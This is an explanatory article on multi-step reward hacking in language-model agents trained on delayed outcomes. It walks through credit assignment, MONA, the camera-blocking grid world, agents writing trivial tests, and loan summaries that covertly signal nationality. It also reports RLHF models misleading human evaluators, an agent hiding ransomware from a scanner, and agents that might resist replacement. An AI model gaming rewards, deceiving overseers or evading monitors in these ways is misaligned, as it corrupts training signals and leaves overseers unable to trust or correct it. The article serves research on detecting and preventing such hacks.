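# Multi-step reward hacking in agents trained on delayed outcomes

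## How agents are trained on the results of long tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-reward behaviour more frequent. AI developers use this method to train agents, which are language models running in software that lets them take many actions in a row, such as editing a file, running it, reading the error message and editing again. On a long task, the reward often comes only at the end. Multi-step reward hacking is a failure of this training in which an agent gets a high reward through several actions that work together in a way its designers did not want.

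### Steps, episodes and returns

In *MONA*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained a language model on a small task that illustrates all the basic terms. The model read a short programming problem in plain English and wrote test cases, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. For the problem "return the largest number in a list", a test might pair the list 3, 9, 4 with the answer 9. The model then wrote the program, given the problem and its own tests. A language model acting as grader scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, less a small penalty if the model wrote fewer than ten. The program scored between 0 and 1 according to how many of those tests it passed, less a small penalty for long code.

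This agent takes two steps. A step is one action by the agent, and it ends when a reward arrives or when the environment (whatever the agent acts on) returns something the next action can depend on. Language models write in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and a single step can contain thousands of them. Writing ten tests is one step because the agent gets nothing back until it has finished the last test. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the first step to the last. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, adds that an episode may end because the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

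The state at each step is the text available to the agent. At the first step this is the problem, and at the second it is the problem and the tests. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. For an agent built on a language model, the policy is the model itself, because its weights determine the probability of each possible continuation. Training the agent means changing those weights.

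The return is the sum of all rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Developers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. If *r* is the reward at each step and *T* the last step, the return from step *i* is

$$G_i = r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T$$

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.9 for the tests and then 0.6 for the program. With a discount factor of γ = 1, the return from the first step is 1.5. With γ = 0.5, the program's reward counts for half, so the return is 1.2. With γ = 0, only the reward for the tests counts, so the return is 0.9.

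Because an agent cannot know its return in advance, the theory gives each state a value, which is the average return the current policy gets from that state. If programs written after a certain set of tests earn about 0.7 on average, the state in which the agent holds those tests has a value of about 0.7. Farquhar and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning (ordinary RL) aims for a policy that chooses, in each state, the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. The agent therefore gets credit for the tests based on both their own grade and the grade the program is expected to earn.

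The optimization horizon is how far ahead this calculation extends. At a horizon of 1, training reinforces an action only by its own reward, as with γ = 0. At a horizon of 2, training also credits the test-writing step in the example with the reward for the program. The developer chooses the optimization horizon, and it need not match the length of the task. For example, a developer can train an agent on a hundred-step task with a horizon of 1.

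### Credit assignment

Most training of language-model agents uses policy-gradient methods, which change the weights directly according to how episodes turned out. For each action in an episode, the procedure computes the direction in which to move the weights so that the same action becomes more probable in the same state. It then multiplies that direction by a score for the action. In symbols, the change in the weights θ is proportional to

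$$\sum_{i} (G_i - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where π is the policy, *a* the action, *s* the state, and *b* a baseline, typically an average of the returns from comparable attempts. Episodes that beat the baseline push their actions up, and the rest push theirs down.

When the only reward comes at the end and γ = 1, the return is the same at every step, so every action in the episode gets the same multiplier, whatever it contributed. Working out which actions deserve the reward is called credit assignment, and the simplest methods do not attempt it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, has the model make a group of attempts at one task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, states that GRPO gives every token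 in an attempt the same credit.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the effect as "sucking supervision through a straw". If a model tries a mathematics problem a hundred times and three attempts reach the correct answer, training makes every token of those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the right path. With the group's average reward of 0.03 as a baseline, each token in a successful attempt gets a weight of +0.97 and each token in a failed one gets −0.03. GRPO also rescales these numbers, but their signs stay the same.

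Training on final outcomes works because useful actions occur more often in successes than in failures, and the difference adds up over many attempts. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts and five succeed, so that each success reinforces the actions in it by +0.5 and each failure by −0.5. If the agent rereads the problem before writing tests in four successes and one failure, that habit gets a net push of +1.5. A habit with no effect, such as putting a joke in the comments, occurs in two successes and two failures and nets zero. In a sample this small, the joke could by chance have occurred in three successes and one failure, and training would then have reinforced it. Karpathy complains about this noise. Training also reinforces any action that goes together with reward, regardless of why it does.

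The noise gets worse as episodes get longer. An answer to a mathematics problem runs from about 500 tokens to 30,000 or more, by Zhang's figures, while an agent's episode commonly takes ten to more than a hundred turns. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an attempt fails because of one wrong command at turn 3, dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty as the mistake.

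Zhang defines credit exactly, as the difference between two expected rewards: what the episode earns with the action the agent took, and what it earns with a reference action taken from the same state, when everything afterwards follows the same rules. To measure the credit due to a set of tests, one would return the agent to the moment before it wrote them, have it write a different set, let it finish the program many times with each set, and compare the average rewards. This is practical for a two-step programming exercise, but not for an agent that has already sent an email or changed a live database, because nobody can restore the earlier state. Zhang counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 that try to distribute credit more finely in language-model training, many of them using estimates that fall short of this comparison. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon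 LLM Agents* (2026), for example, revises the value of each step after the episode is over, based on how it ended.

### Outcome reward and step-level reward

Rewards come in two forms. An outcome reward depends on the result of the task and usually arrives at the end. A step-level reward depends on how good a single step looks. In the small programming task, the grade for the tests is a step-level reward, and the score from running the program is an outcome reward. Many training setups for agents have only an outcome reward. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which the agent receives a question, takes a series of actions with a tool, gives a final answer, and gets a reward of 1 or 0 for that answer alone.

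An attempt that got nearly everything right and one that went nowhere both score 0. *ProCredit* (2026) therefore objects that outcome rewards discard how much progress an agent made and when. Patel, in *bits per sample*, contrasts ordinary language-model training, where every token supplies a signal, with an attempt of tens of thousands of tokens that ends in a single reward. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and at Karpathy's success rate of three in a hundred it carries about a fifth of a bit on average.

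Step-level reward improves training where developers can get it. Chen and colleagues recount the standard evidence, an experiment by Lightman and co-workers on mathematics problems. A reward model (a model trained to predict human grades) did significantly better when it learned from grades for each line of reasoning than when it learned only from final answers. The better model needed 800,000 human labels, which Chen and colleagues judge too expensive for any agent task. Some developers instead generate the grades automatically by running many continuations from each intermediate point to see how often they succeed, but *TRCA* (2026) notes that this adds a computing burden.

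Checking an outcome takes little work by comparison. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and for a mathematics problem, as Karpathy told Patel, the check just compares two answers. Grading a half-finished solution is much less clear-cut, because the grader has to decide how much credit to give a plausible plan that the agent has not yet carried out. An outcome check avoids that decision and needs no expert to follow the attempt. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction, according to MIT Technology Review's reporting as relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

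Outcome rewards also do not specify how an agent should succeed. An agent trained to imitate people or please a grader at each step tends toward methods they already recognise as good, while an agent rewarded only for succeeding may find others. The well-known example is from the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game how strong it was. Farquhar and colleagues point out that no human overseer could have predicted the move's advantage. In this literature, an overseer is the person, group or model that judges an agent's actions and supplies the reward. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, so an overseer's opinion of the move did not matter.

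Zhang reports that reinforcement learning for language models relies increasingly on outcome rewards, and the tasks have become long. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Results on everyday research work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents independently completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

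### Reward hacking

All of this training relies on the reward as a proxy for what the designers want. Reward hacking occurs when an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues trace it to a mismatch between the designers' intention and the rule that computes the reward. In chess the two match, because the rules define winning. In a video game such as StarCraft, the designers may take for granted a limit on actions per minute, which they must remember to write into the rule. For a conversation or open-ended work on a computer, nobody can write down everything that matters. The observed reward (what the training signal measures) can then rise while true performance (how well the agent does what its designers want) stays flat or falls.

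Karpathy told Patel about a team that was training a model on mathematics problems and using a second language model to judge the solutions. The reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. When the team read the solutions, they found text that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had not seen such a string in training and gave it full marks.

Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a system does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A model that learns to write "dhdhdhdh" because a judge rewards it may do the same on problems it has never seen, and the judge will still reward it. More varied training problems would not help, because the fault lies in the reward. The usual fix, which Farquhar and colleagues call patching, is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward so that the behaviour no longer scores well. Here, one could show the judge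 the nonsense string with a score of zero. Patching works only if the overseer can recognise the behaviour as bad, which in this case requires only reading the output.

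## What counts as a multi-step reward hack, and why an overseer may miss it

The string "dhdhdhdh" got a perfect score as soon as the judge read it. In other hacks, the agent does something early in the episode so that a later action will score well. Farquhar and colleagues define single-step reward hacking as an agent taking an undesired action and receiving a high reward for it. They define multi-step reward hacking as an agent following an undesired strategy over several steps and achieving a high return, where at least two of those steps are jointly necessary but individually insufficient for that return.

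### Testing the definition on cases

The clearest example is a small grid world that Farquhar and colleagues took from a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong. The grid contains an agent, two boxes and a hole, and the designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode once a box appears there, but the agent gets 1 point for every box that goes in. The agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole, for 2 points.

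The agent earns 2 points only if it blocks the camera and then pushes in more than one box. It gets 1 point if it pushes in only one box after blocking the camera, and the episode also ends at 1 point if it never blocks the camera. Blocking the camera is a preparatory step, meaning an early step that leads to reward only through what it makes possible later. It earns no points itself, and the agent loses 0.01 points for each move.

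The same comparison works for any pair of steps. Let *a* be the early action and *b* the late one, and let *a′* and *b′* be what the agent would ordinarily do instead. If *G* is the return, the two steps belong to a multi-step hack when the strategy is undesired and

$$G(a,b) > G(a,b') \quad\text{and}\quad G(a,b) > G(a',b)$$

with only the left-hand return counting as high.

Hard-coding the expected test answers is a single-step hack. In the small programming task, where the agent writes tests and then a program to pass them, the program can compare its input with each test and return the listed answer. For example, it returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 4 but nothing useful for a list that isn't in the tests. This works whether the tests are easy or thorough, so the agent doesn't need to set up the hack when it writes them. David Lindner, one of the researchers behind the task, told the podcaster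 Daniel Filan that this sometimes happened in their experiments and that a penalty for long programs prevented it. The penalty was 0.002 points per character, so ten comparisons of 40 characters each would subtract 0.8 from the 1 point awarded for passing every test.

Sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, is also a single-step hack when a chatbot gets a high rating for that one reply. The hack would be multi-step if the chatbot had to win the user's trust over several messages before the user would rate bad advice highly.

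A good plan can have the same structure as a multi-step reward hack. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol paid off through the moves that followed it, but it was not a hack, because the reward in Go matches what the designers want. When the reward might be wrong and experts cannot follow an agent's strategy, the agent may have found something good that people had missed, or it may have reached an unusual situation in which the reward rule gives the wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an overseer cannot count on being able to tell which.

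Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the move is a weaker example than its reputation suggests. Lee Sedol was away from the board when AlphaGo played it, and he thought hard about it when he returned instead of dismissing it. Commentators found it unusual but seemed to follow the idea once they saw it. Filan thinks some opening moves that Go programs have introduced since are better examples. Some of these look bad until a player works through about ten further moves, in a game that typically lasts around 200.

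The definition is hardest to apply to the hack that Farquhar and colleagues observed in the programming task. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, an agent trained with ordinary RL wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both the input and the answer. Its program then returned the input unchanged. Every test was correct and the program passed all ten, but it could not sort. The difficulty is that a correct program would have passed them too:

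| Tests | Program that returns its input | Program that sorts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one sorted list | Passes all | Passes all |
| Varied lists, mostly unsorted | Fails most | Passes all |

Thorough tests with a correct program earn about as much as easy tests with a trivial one, so on a literal reading, neither half of the hack is necessary for a high return. The trivial program's only advantage is that it leaves out the call to the sorting function, which saves eight characters, worth 0.016 points.

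The hack does fit the definition if one compares it with what this agent would otherwise have done. Farquhar and colleagues prompted their model to act as a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve, and its early programs contained obvious mistakes. Tests that do not require sorting help an agent a lot if it cannot reliably sort a list, but hardly at all if it always writes correct programs. The hack also fits if the result in question is a *wrong* program getting full marks. That result requires both halves of the hack, because a wrong program fails thorough tests, and easy tests do no harm when the program is right.

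Farquhar and colleagues test how many steps a hack needs by comparing the agent with a model that has not gone through the same training. In another of their tasks, an agent summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the summary. They built the data so that nationality predicts the right answer, and an agent can score higher by conveying it through the summary's tone. To see whether this hack needed both steps, they had the other model make the decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary RL, the other model earned nearly as much reward as the agent did. They call this a single-step hack because a slanted summary was enough to sway an ordinary decision-maker. By the end of training, about half of the agent's reward depended on the agent making the decision, because it had learned to read the signals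 in its own summaries.

This check measures how much the late step matters, whether or not the agent is hacking. An agent that wrote neutral summaries also scored about 50% on it, because it had learned in training to make better decisions.

### Where a step ends

Each of these classifications depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If the agent writes its tests and program in a single output, and the designers score the two together, the easy tests and the trivial program become one action with one reward. The hack is then single-step, even though the agent may write the same text.

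Conversely, splitting a step can turn a single-step hack into a multi-step one. Hard-coding is single-step when the tests are already in the agent's prompt. In a real code repository, the agent may first have to open the test file, and it can write the comparisons only after the environment returns the file's contents. Hard-coding is then a multi-step hack, because opening the file is necessary but earns no reward.

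The boundary may also affect how hard the result is to judge. When the agent receives responses along the way, its later actions can depend on them. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesise that this makes several steps harder to evaluate than one step of similar length.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of the grid-world experiment, describes multi-step strategies as "individually innocuous" actions that jointly produce an unintended outcome. This is narrower than the original definition, which covers how steps combine to produce a return, whether or not anyone would notice. An agent that openly switches off a monitor and then exploits its absence meets the original definition because it needs both steps, but switching off a monitor is not innocuous.

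Multi-step reward hacking overlaps with reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that produces its reward. Blocking the camera is an example of both, but an agent that overwrote its score with one command would be tampering in a single step. The camera trick would earn just as much reward on a new grid, so it is not overfitting. In goal misgeneralization, the reward may have been correct throughout training, but the agent learned a different goal that happened to fit it and pursues that goal in new situations. Filan distinguishes bad behaviour that training rewarded from bad behaviour that it never rewarded, and reward hacking is the first kind.

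### What an overseer can detect

Whether a hack is undetectable depends on the overseer. It is undetectable to an overseer who cannot tell it from acceptable behaviour with the evidence, skill and time they have. A different overseer, or the same one with better records, might spot it at once.

An overseer can miss that a single action is bad, as when a reviewer approves a program with a subtle error. An overseer can also judge every action correctly and still miss that the sequence is bad. Each of the ten identical tests was valid and gave the right answer, so a grader who checks them one at a time will find no fault. In the loan task, a summary that emphasizes an applicant's weak finances looks like ordinary caution. To find the pattern, an overseer would have to compare summaries for applicants who differ only in nationality.

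Studies disagree sharply about how well language models work as overseers. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming tasks, found them highly effective. *BenchShield* (2026) found much worse performance from a model that saw the task description, the transcript of the agent's actions and the final result. Across 40 attempts, the model correctly identified whether the agent had hacked the reward 36.4% of the time, worse than a coin toss. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate attempts.

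An overseer may miss a hack partly because it lacks the necessary evidence. The judge in *BenchShield* had no records from the host machine and no record of how the score was produced. A transcript shows what an agent attempted, but an overseer may also need the grader's source code and a record of what the grader received to know whether the attempt affected the reward. *BenchShield* used such evidence to determine the correct labels but withheld it from the judge. Its sample of 40 is small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

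*EvilGenie* checked by hand only the attempts that at least one detection method had flagged, and assumed the rest were honest. A hack that every method missed would not have counted against the judges. The benchmark can show that judges catch many recognisable hacks, but its count of hacks is a lower bound.

### Why more steps make oversight harder

Farquhar and colleagues give three reasons why multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect. One is the number of possible plans. An agent with ten options at each step has ten possible one-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans. Lindner also told Filan that, with the step size fixed, an agent has many more ways to trick an overseer in ten steps than in one. Step size matters because a single output of a few thousand tokens already allows more possible texts than anyone could check.

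Another reason is that early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. Blocking the camera physically obstructs the evaluation, and writing easy tests lowers the standard the program has to meet. Conversations can have a similar effect on a language-model judge. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examined 34 transcripts for each judge to find out why it caught some hacks and missed others. When a user in the transcript had failed to recognise a hack and accepted the solution, the judge frequently cited that acceptance and marked the attempt as harmless. Judges were also too trusting when the agent was open about a flaw, such as inefficient code. An agent could in principle mislead a judge by winning a user's approval early, though the study did not train an agent to do so.

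Farquhar and colleagues consider the most important reason to be that a long attempt can lead into unfamiliar situations. As Lindner described it to Filan, the first steps might look a little odd, but not terrible. Some steps later, the agent is in a situation that people do not understand at all, and they begin to trust the numerical score more than their own judgement. Suppose an agent whose job is to speed up a database gradually replaces the company's tools with its own. By the end, the engineers may have no independent way to check the speed it reports, which makes a wrong score especially damaging.

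### The limits of fixing the reward afterwards

Patching a reward after someone discovers a hack has worked reasonably well so far. Farquhar and colleagues list four assumptions behind this approach. The first is that the overseer can recognise the behaviour as bad, which may not remain true. They expect that agents will eventually behave in undesired ways without anyone being able to tell where something went wrong, or even that something did.

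The designers must find a change that removes the problem without breaking the agent, such as adding a term to the reward or retraining the model that computes it. They must then be able to switch off the current agent and install the corrected one. This could be difficult if the agent handles a complicated task in real time, or if it has reasons to resist replacement. They must do all this before the agent does serious damage. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) considered the assumptions about replacement and speed reasonable for systems of that time, but doubted that they would always hold.

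A patch can also make bad behaviour harder to find. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money using a computer, which discovers that it can send people ransomware that locks their files until they pay. The overseer didn't expect this, but a basic scanner that checks all outgoing code catches it. If the developers then train the agent against the scanner with ordinary RL, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner no longer recognises it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. The first assumption held in this example, because the overseer did notice the hack, but the patch failed because it penalised the agent only when the scanner caught it.

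Developers can also limit reward hacking without first detecting it, by penalising an agent for moving too far from the original model or by stopping training early. But the distance between two models is not directly related to how dangerous an action is, and developers who cannot see a hack have no good way to decide how strong the penalty should be.

### Human evaluators and convincing errors

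*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the assumption that an overseer can recognise bad behaviour, using about 150 hours of human evaluation. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the reward usually comes from a reward model trained on people's judgements.

One task asked a model to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choose between two answers to a question and argue for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for it, one trained on evaluations of answers and arguments on this kind of task and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. The second task was to write programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for code. In a pilot study, evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded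 the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

The researchers then recruited 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the code and write their own tests. All evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes.

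| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers.

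The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. The trained model's programs were harder to judge because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and the students relied more on tests as a result. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the evaluator and the original model's did not, although the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, against 58.3% for the original's. On the reading task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented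 more believable evidence.

The flawed reward appears to be responsible. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but the detector did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model.

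The study used models with about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and gave evaluators only a few minutes. It did not test whether more capable evaluators would have done better. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later reported related problems in other settings. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from an evaluator, a 48% increase. On a marketplace benchmark, unverified claims rose by 55.6% and paltering by 57.8%. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, so checking each statement separately would not expose it.

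People can also miss errors even when training has not made them persuasive. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes introduced a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident when they missed a silent defect. Some ran only generic checks that could not reveal the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Training that rewards human approval therefore relies on overseers who already miss many errors.

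### Are single-step hacks easier to catch?

Wen and colleagues tested only single responses, so the hacks were single-step, and evaluators approved many of them. Farquhar and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves single-step hacks in place because they expect them to be easier to detect and prevent. Wen's result is some evidence against that expectation, though Farquhar and colleagues claim only that it "often" holds and call their argument pragmatic.

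Oversight works well against crude hacks. A reviewer who opens a hard-coded program will see a list of test inputs beside their answers, and a length penalty can cancel the reward gained by hard-coding. Language-model judges also do better when they can point to something specific, which a well-argued wrong answer doesn't give them. In the successful detections that *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* examined, judges usually quoted a particular piece of code, such as a hard-coded pattern or an error handler that silently let a failure pass.

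Lindner also expects multi-step hacks to do more harm, because an agent can accomplish more in several steps. This is plausible for flattery, where one misleading reply usually has a limited effect. But Filan pointed out that flattery can corrupt an overseer's judgement quickly, so feedback may become unreliable even within a short step.

A hack can be hard to detect even if it takes only one step. Suppose an agent writes a 20,000-line program in one output and gets a reward when it finishes. The program could contain a serious flaw and code that hides the flaw from later checks. This is a single-step hack because the agent received nothing from the environment while it was writing, but a reviewer might be no more likely to find it than if the agent had written the program in fifty stages. Even a short step can have large effects, such as a command that deletes a company's only copy of its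 records.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that very long or high-impact single steps are also very hard to evaluate. Their argument holds only if designers keep each step small enough to judge accurately. Researchers have yet to measure whether small steps are easier to oversee than sequences of the same total length. A direct test would give the same overseers single-step and multi-step hacks of equal length and compare how many of each they caught. Wen and colleagues studied only single responses, and Farquhar and colleagues did not measure how often people detected either kind of hack.

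## Why delayed reward reinforces the preparatory steps

An overseer who misses a hack cannot penalise it, but this alone does not explain why an agent would learn the hack. Writing easy tests earns no extra reward at the time, and blocking a camera costs a few moves. Ordinary RL reinforces such preparatory steps when four conditions hold:

1. The measured outcome differs from what the designers want.
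2. Some early action raises the measured outcome without raising the wanted one.
3. The agent sometimes takes that action during training.
4. Training credits the action with the reward that arrives later.

When an early action leads to a later reward, training tends to make that action more frequent, whether or not anyone recognises its purpose. An overseer's understanding affects training only if it changes the reward.

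### The four conditions

Rewards for open-ended work nearly always differ from what the designers want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions are rarely perfect and often combine people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. In the small programming task, passing the agent's own tests indicates a working program only if the tests are good.

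The agent can raise its score by writing easier tests early in the episode. A bad program will pass more of these tests, even though they do nothing to improve it.

The agent also has to try this action before reward can reinforce it. A language model picks each token at random from likely continuations, so it writes different tests on each attempt at the same problem, and some will be easier than others. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that their models tried such strategies during training.

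Ordinary RL meets the last condition by design. In symbols, the policy it aims for is

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big]\Big)$$

Here *a* is any action available in the current state, and 𝔼 averages over what may happen afterwards if the agent keeps following the policy. The formula gives a preparatory step a high value if the later rewards are large enough, even if the step itself earns little or nothing. No term depends on what the designers wanted or on how the later reward came about.

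Developers usually want outcome reward to reinforce the earlier steps that led to it. An agent gets no reward for reading the documentation before it writes a program, but training on the outcome still reinforces the reading, because the program then works more often. Training reinforces writing easy tests for the same reason, since the program then passes more often. Outcome reward can correct for an overseer who sees no point in the reading, but it can also outweigh a justified objection to the tests.

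### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the grade for the tests counted for a tenth as much as the score for the program, so a grade of 0.95 was worth 0.095. Suppose that thorough tests get this grade and easy tests get a slightly lower one. The agent is a weak programmer whose programs pass 60% of thorough tests, but almost anything it writes passes the easy ones. With a discount factor of γ = 1, the returns are:

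| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Return from the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.095 | 0.60 | 0.695 |
| Easy | 0.090 | 1.00 | 1.090 |

If the agent writes easy tests in 2% of its attempts, its average return is 0.98 × 0.695 + 0.02 × 1.090, or about 0.703. An action's advantage is its return minus this average. The advantage is +0.387 for easy tests and −0.008 for thorough tests. Policy-gradient training therefore makes easy tests more likely and thorough tests less likely, even though thorough tests got the better grade.

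At first, the average push towards easy tests grows as they become more common. If *p* is the share of attempts with easy tests, the push is *p*(1 − *p*) × 0.395, where 0.395 is the difference between the two returns. This is about 0.008 when *p* is 2% and about 0.099 when *p* is 50%, nearly thirteen times as much. A hack can therefore stay rare for a while and then quickly become common.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small language model quickly learned to exploit a loophole while training on mathematics problems. The measured reward reached about 0.9 within about 50 updates to the model's weights. The true reward, measured with the loophole closed, peaked at about 0.5 but had fallen to 0.19 after one pass through the training problems and to zero after two. The model could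 use the loophole in a single response, so the experiment shows how quickly training can reinforce an exploit but not how readily an agent finds one that takes several steps.

Real returns are noisier than those in the table. A program will sometimes pass all the thorough tests by luck, and training compares only a limited number of attempts at a time. If an agent writes easy tests in 2% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 28% chance of including at least one with easy tests. Groups without one give training no information about easy tests, so the push towards them appears only as an average over many groups.

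More accurate credit assignment would not stop delayed reward from reinforcing the preparatory step. Zhang's definition gives easy tests a credit of exactly 0.395 when thorough tests are the reference action, so a perfect method would attribute the higher score to that step.

Discounting later rewards also does little unless the discount is extreme. With γ = 0.5, easy tests still earn more reward than thorough ones, 0.590 to 0.395. Thorough tests earn more only if γ is below 0.0125, where the program's score has almost no effect on the reward for writing the tests. MONA removes that effect completely.

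The agent's ability matters much more. If its programs passed all the thorough tests, those tests would return 1.095 and training would slightly favour them. Easy tests return more whenever the agent's programs pass fewer than 99.5% of the thorough ones, and the gap grows as the thorough tests become harder to pass.

An experiment with a small language model fits this pattern. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the model on programming problems where it could get full marks by replacing the function that ran the tests. On hard problems, 20% of which it could initially solve, the model learned to hack in every training run without a monitor. On easier problems, 49% of which it could initially solve, it learned to hack in 60% of such runs, and the hacking began about 70 updates later on average.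 The loophole was the same in both sets, but the model earned more reward from honest solutions on the easier one.

### Step-level rewards in the same sum

A natural response, called process supervision, is to reward good steps as well as good results. Uesato and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues developed it further in the mathematics experiment described earlier.

However, Farquhar and colleagues point out that step-level rewards may not prevent reward hacking if ordinary RL still adds them to later rewards. The agent then has an incentive to follow a process that looks good and produces a high outcome reward. The worked example already includes a step-level reward, the grade for the tests. Thorough tests earn 0.005 more on that grade, while easy tests earn 0.40 more on the program's score.

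An extra penalty on easy tests would have to exceed 0.395 to reverse the preference. Lowering their grade cannot create a penalty this large because the grade counts for only a tenth as much as the program's score. Even if the grader gave easy tests zero, their return would be 1.00, compared with 0.695 for thorough tests.

The developers could give the grade more weight, but the grader in the example scores the two kinds of test almost the same, at 0.95 and 0.90, so the grade would have to count for more than eight times as much as the program's score. At that weight, a difference of 0.125 in the test grade would be worth as much as the difference between a program that passes nothing and one that passes everything. Training would then strongly reinforce any quirk in the grader's judgement.

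A better grader would need much less weight. If it scored the easy tests 0.20 because they covered almost nothing, thorough tests would earn more total reward once the grade counted for a little over half as much as the program's score. Step-level rewards can therefore remove the incentive, but only if the overseer recognises the problem and penalises it by more than the agent stands to gain later.

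The gain may be hard to estimate because it depends on steps that have not happened yet. Suppose the agent writes one set of tests and then uses it for twenty programs. If easy tests raise each program's score from 0.60 to 1.00, the penalty has to be almost 8 to offset the gain. The tests are the same whether the agent uses them once or twenty times, so an overseer who looks only at the tests cannot tell that the penalty must be twenty times as large.

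Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give a general condition for when step-level rewards change which behaviour is best. They address the opposite concern, that badly chosen step-level rewards might lead an agent away from the best outcome. They prove that maximising the sum of step-level rewards is guaranteed to maximise the outcome reward only if, at every point in the episode, every action that is best for the step-level sum is also best for the outcome reward. This condition depends on each action's cumulative value, so it cannot be checked from the score of a single step.

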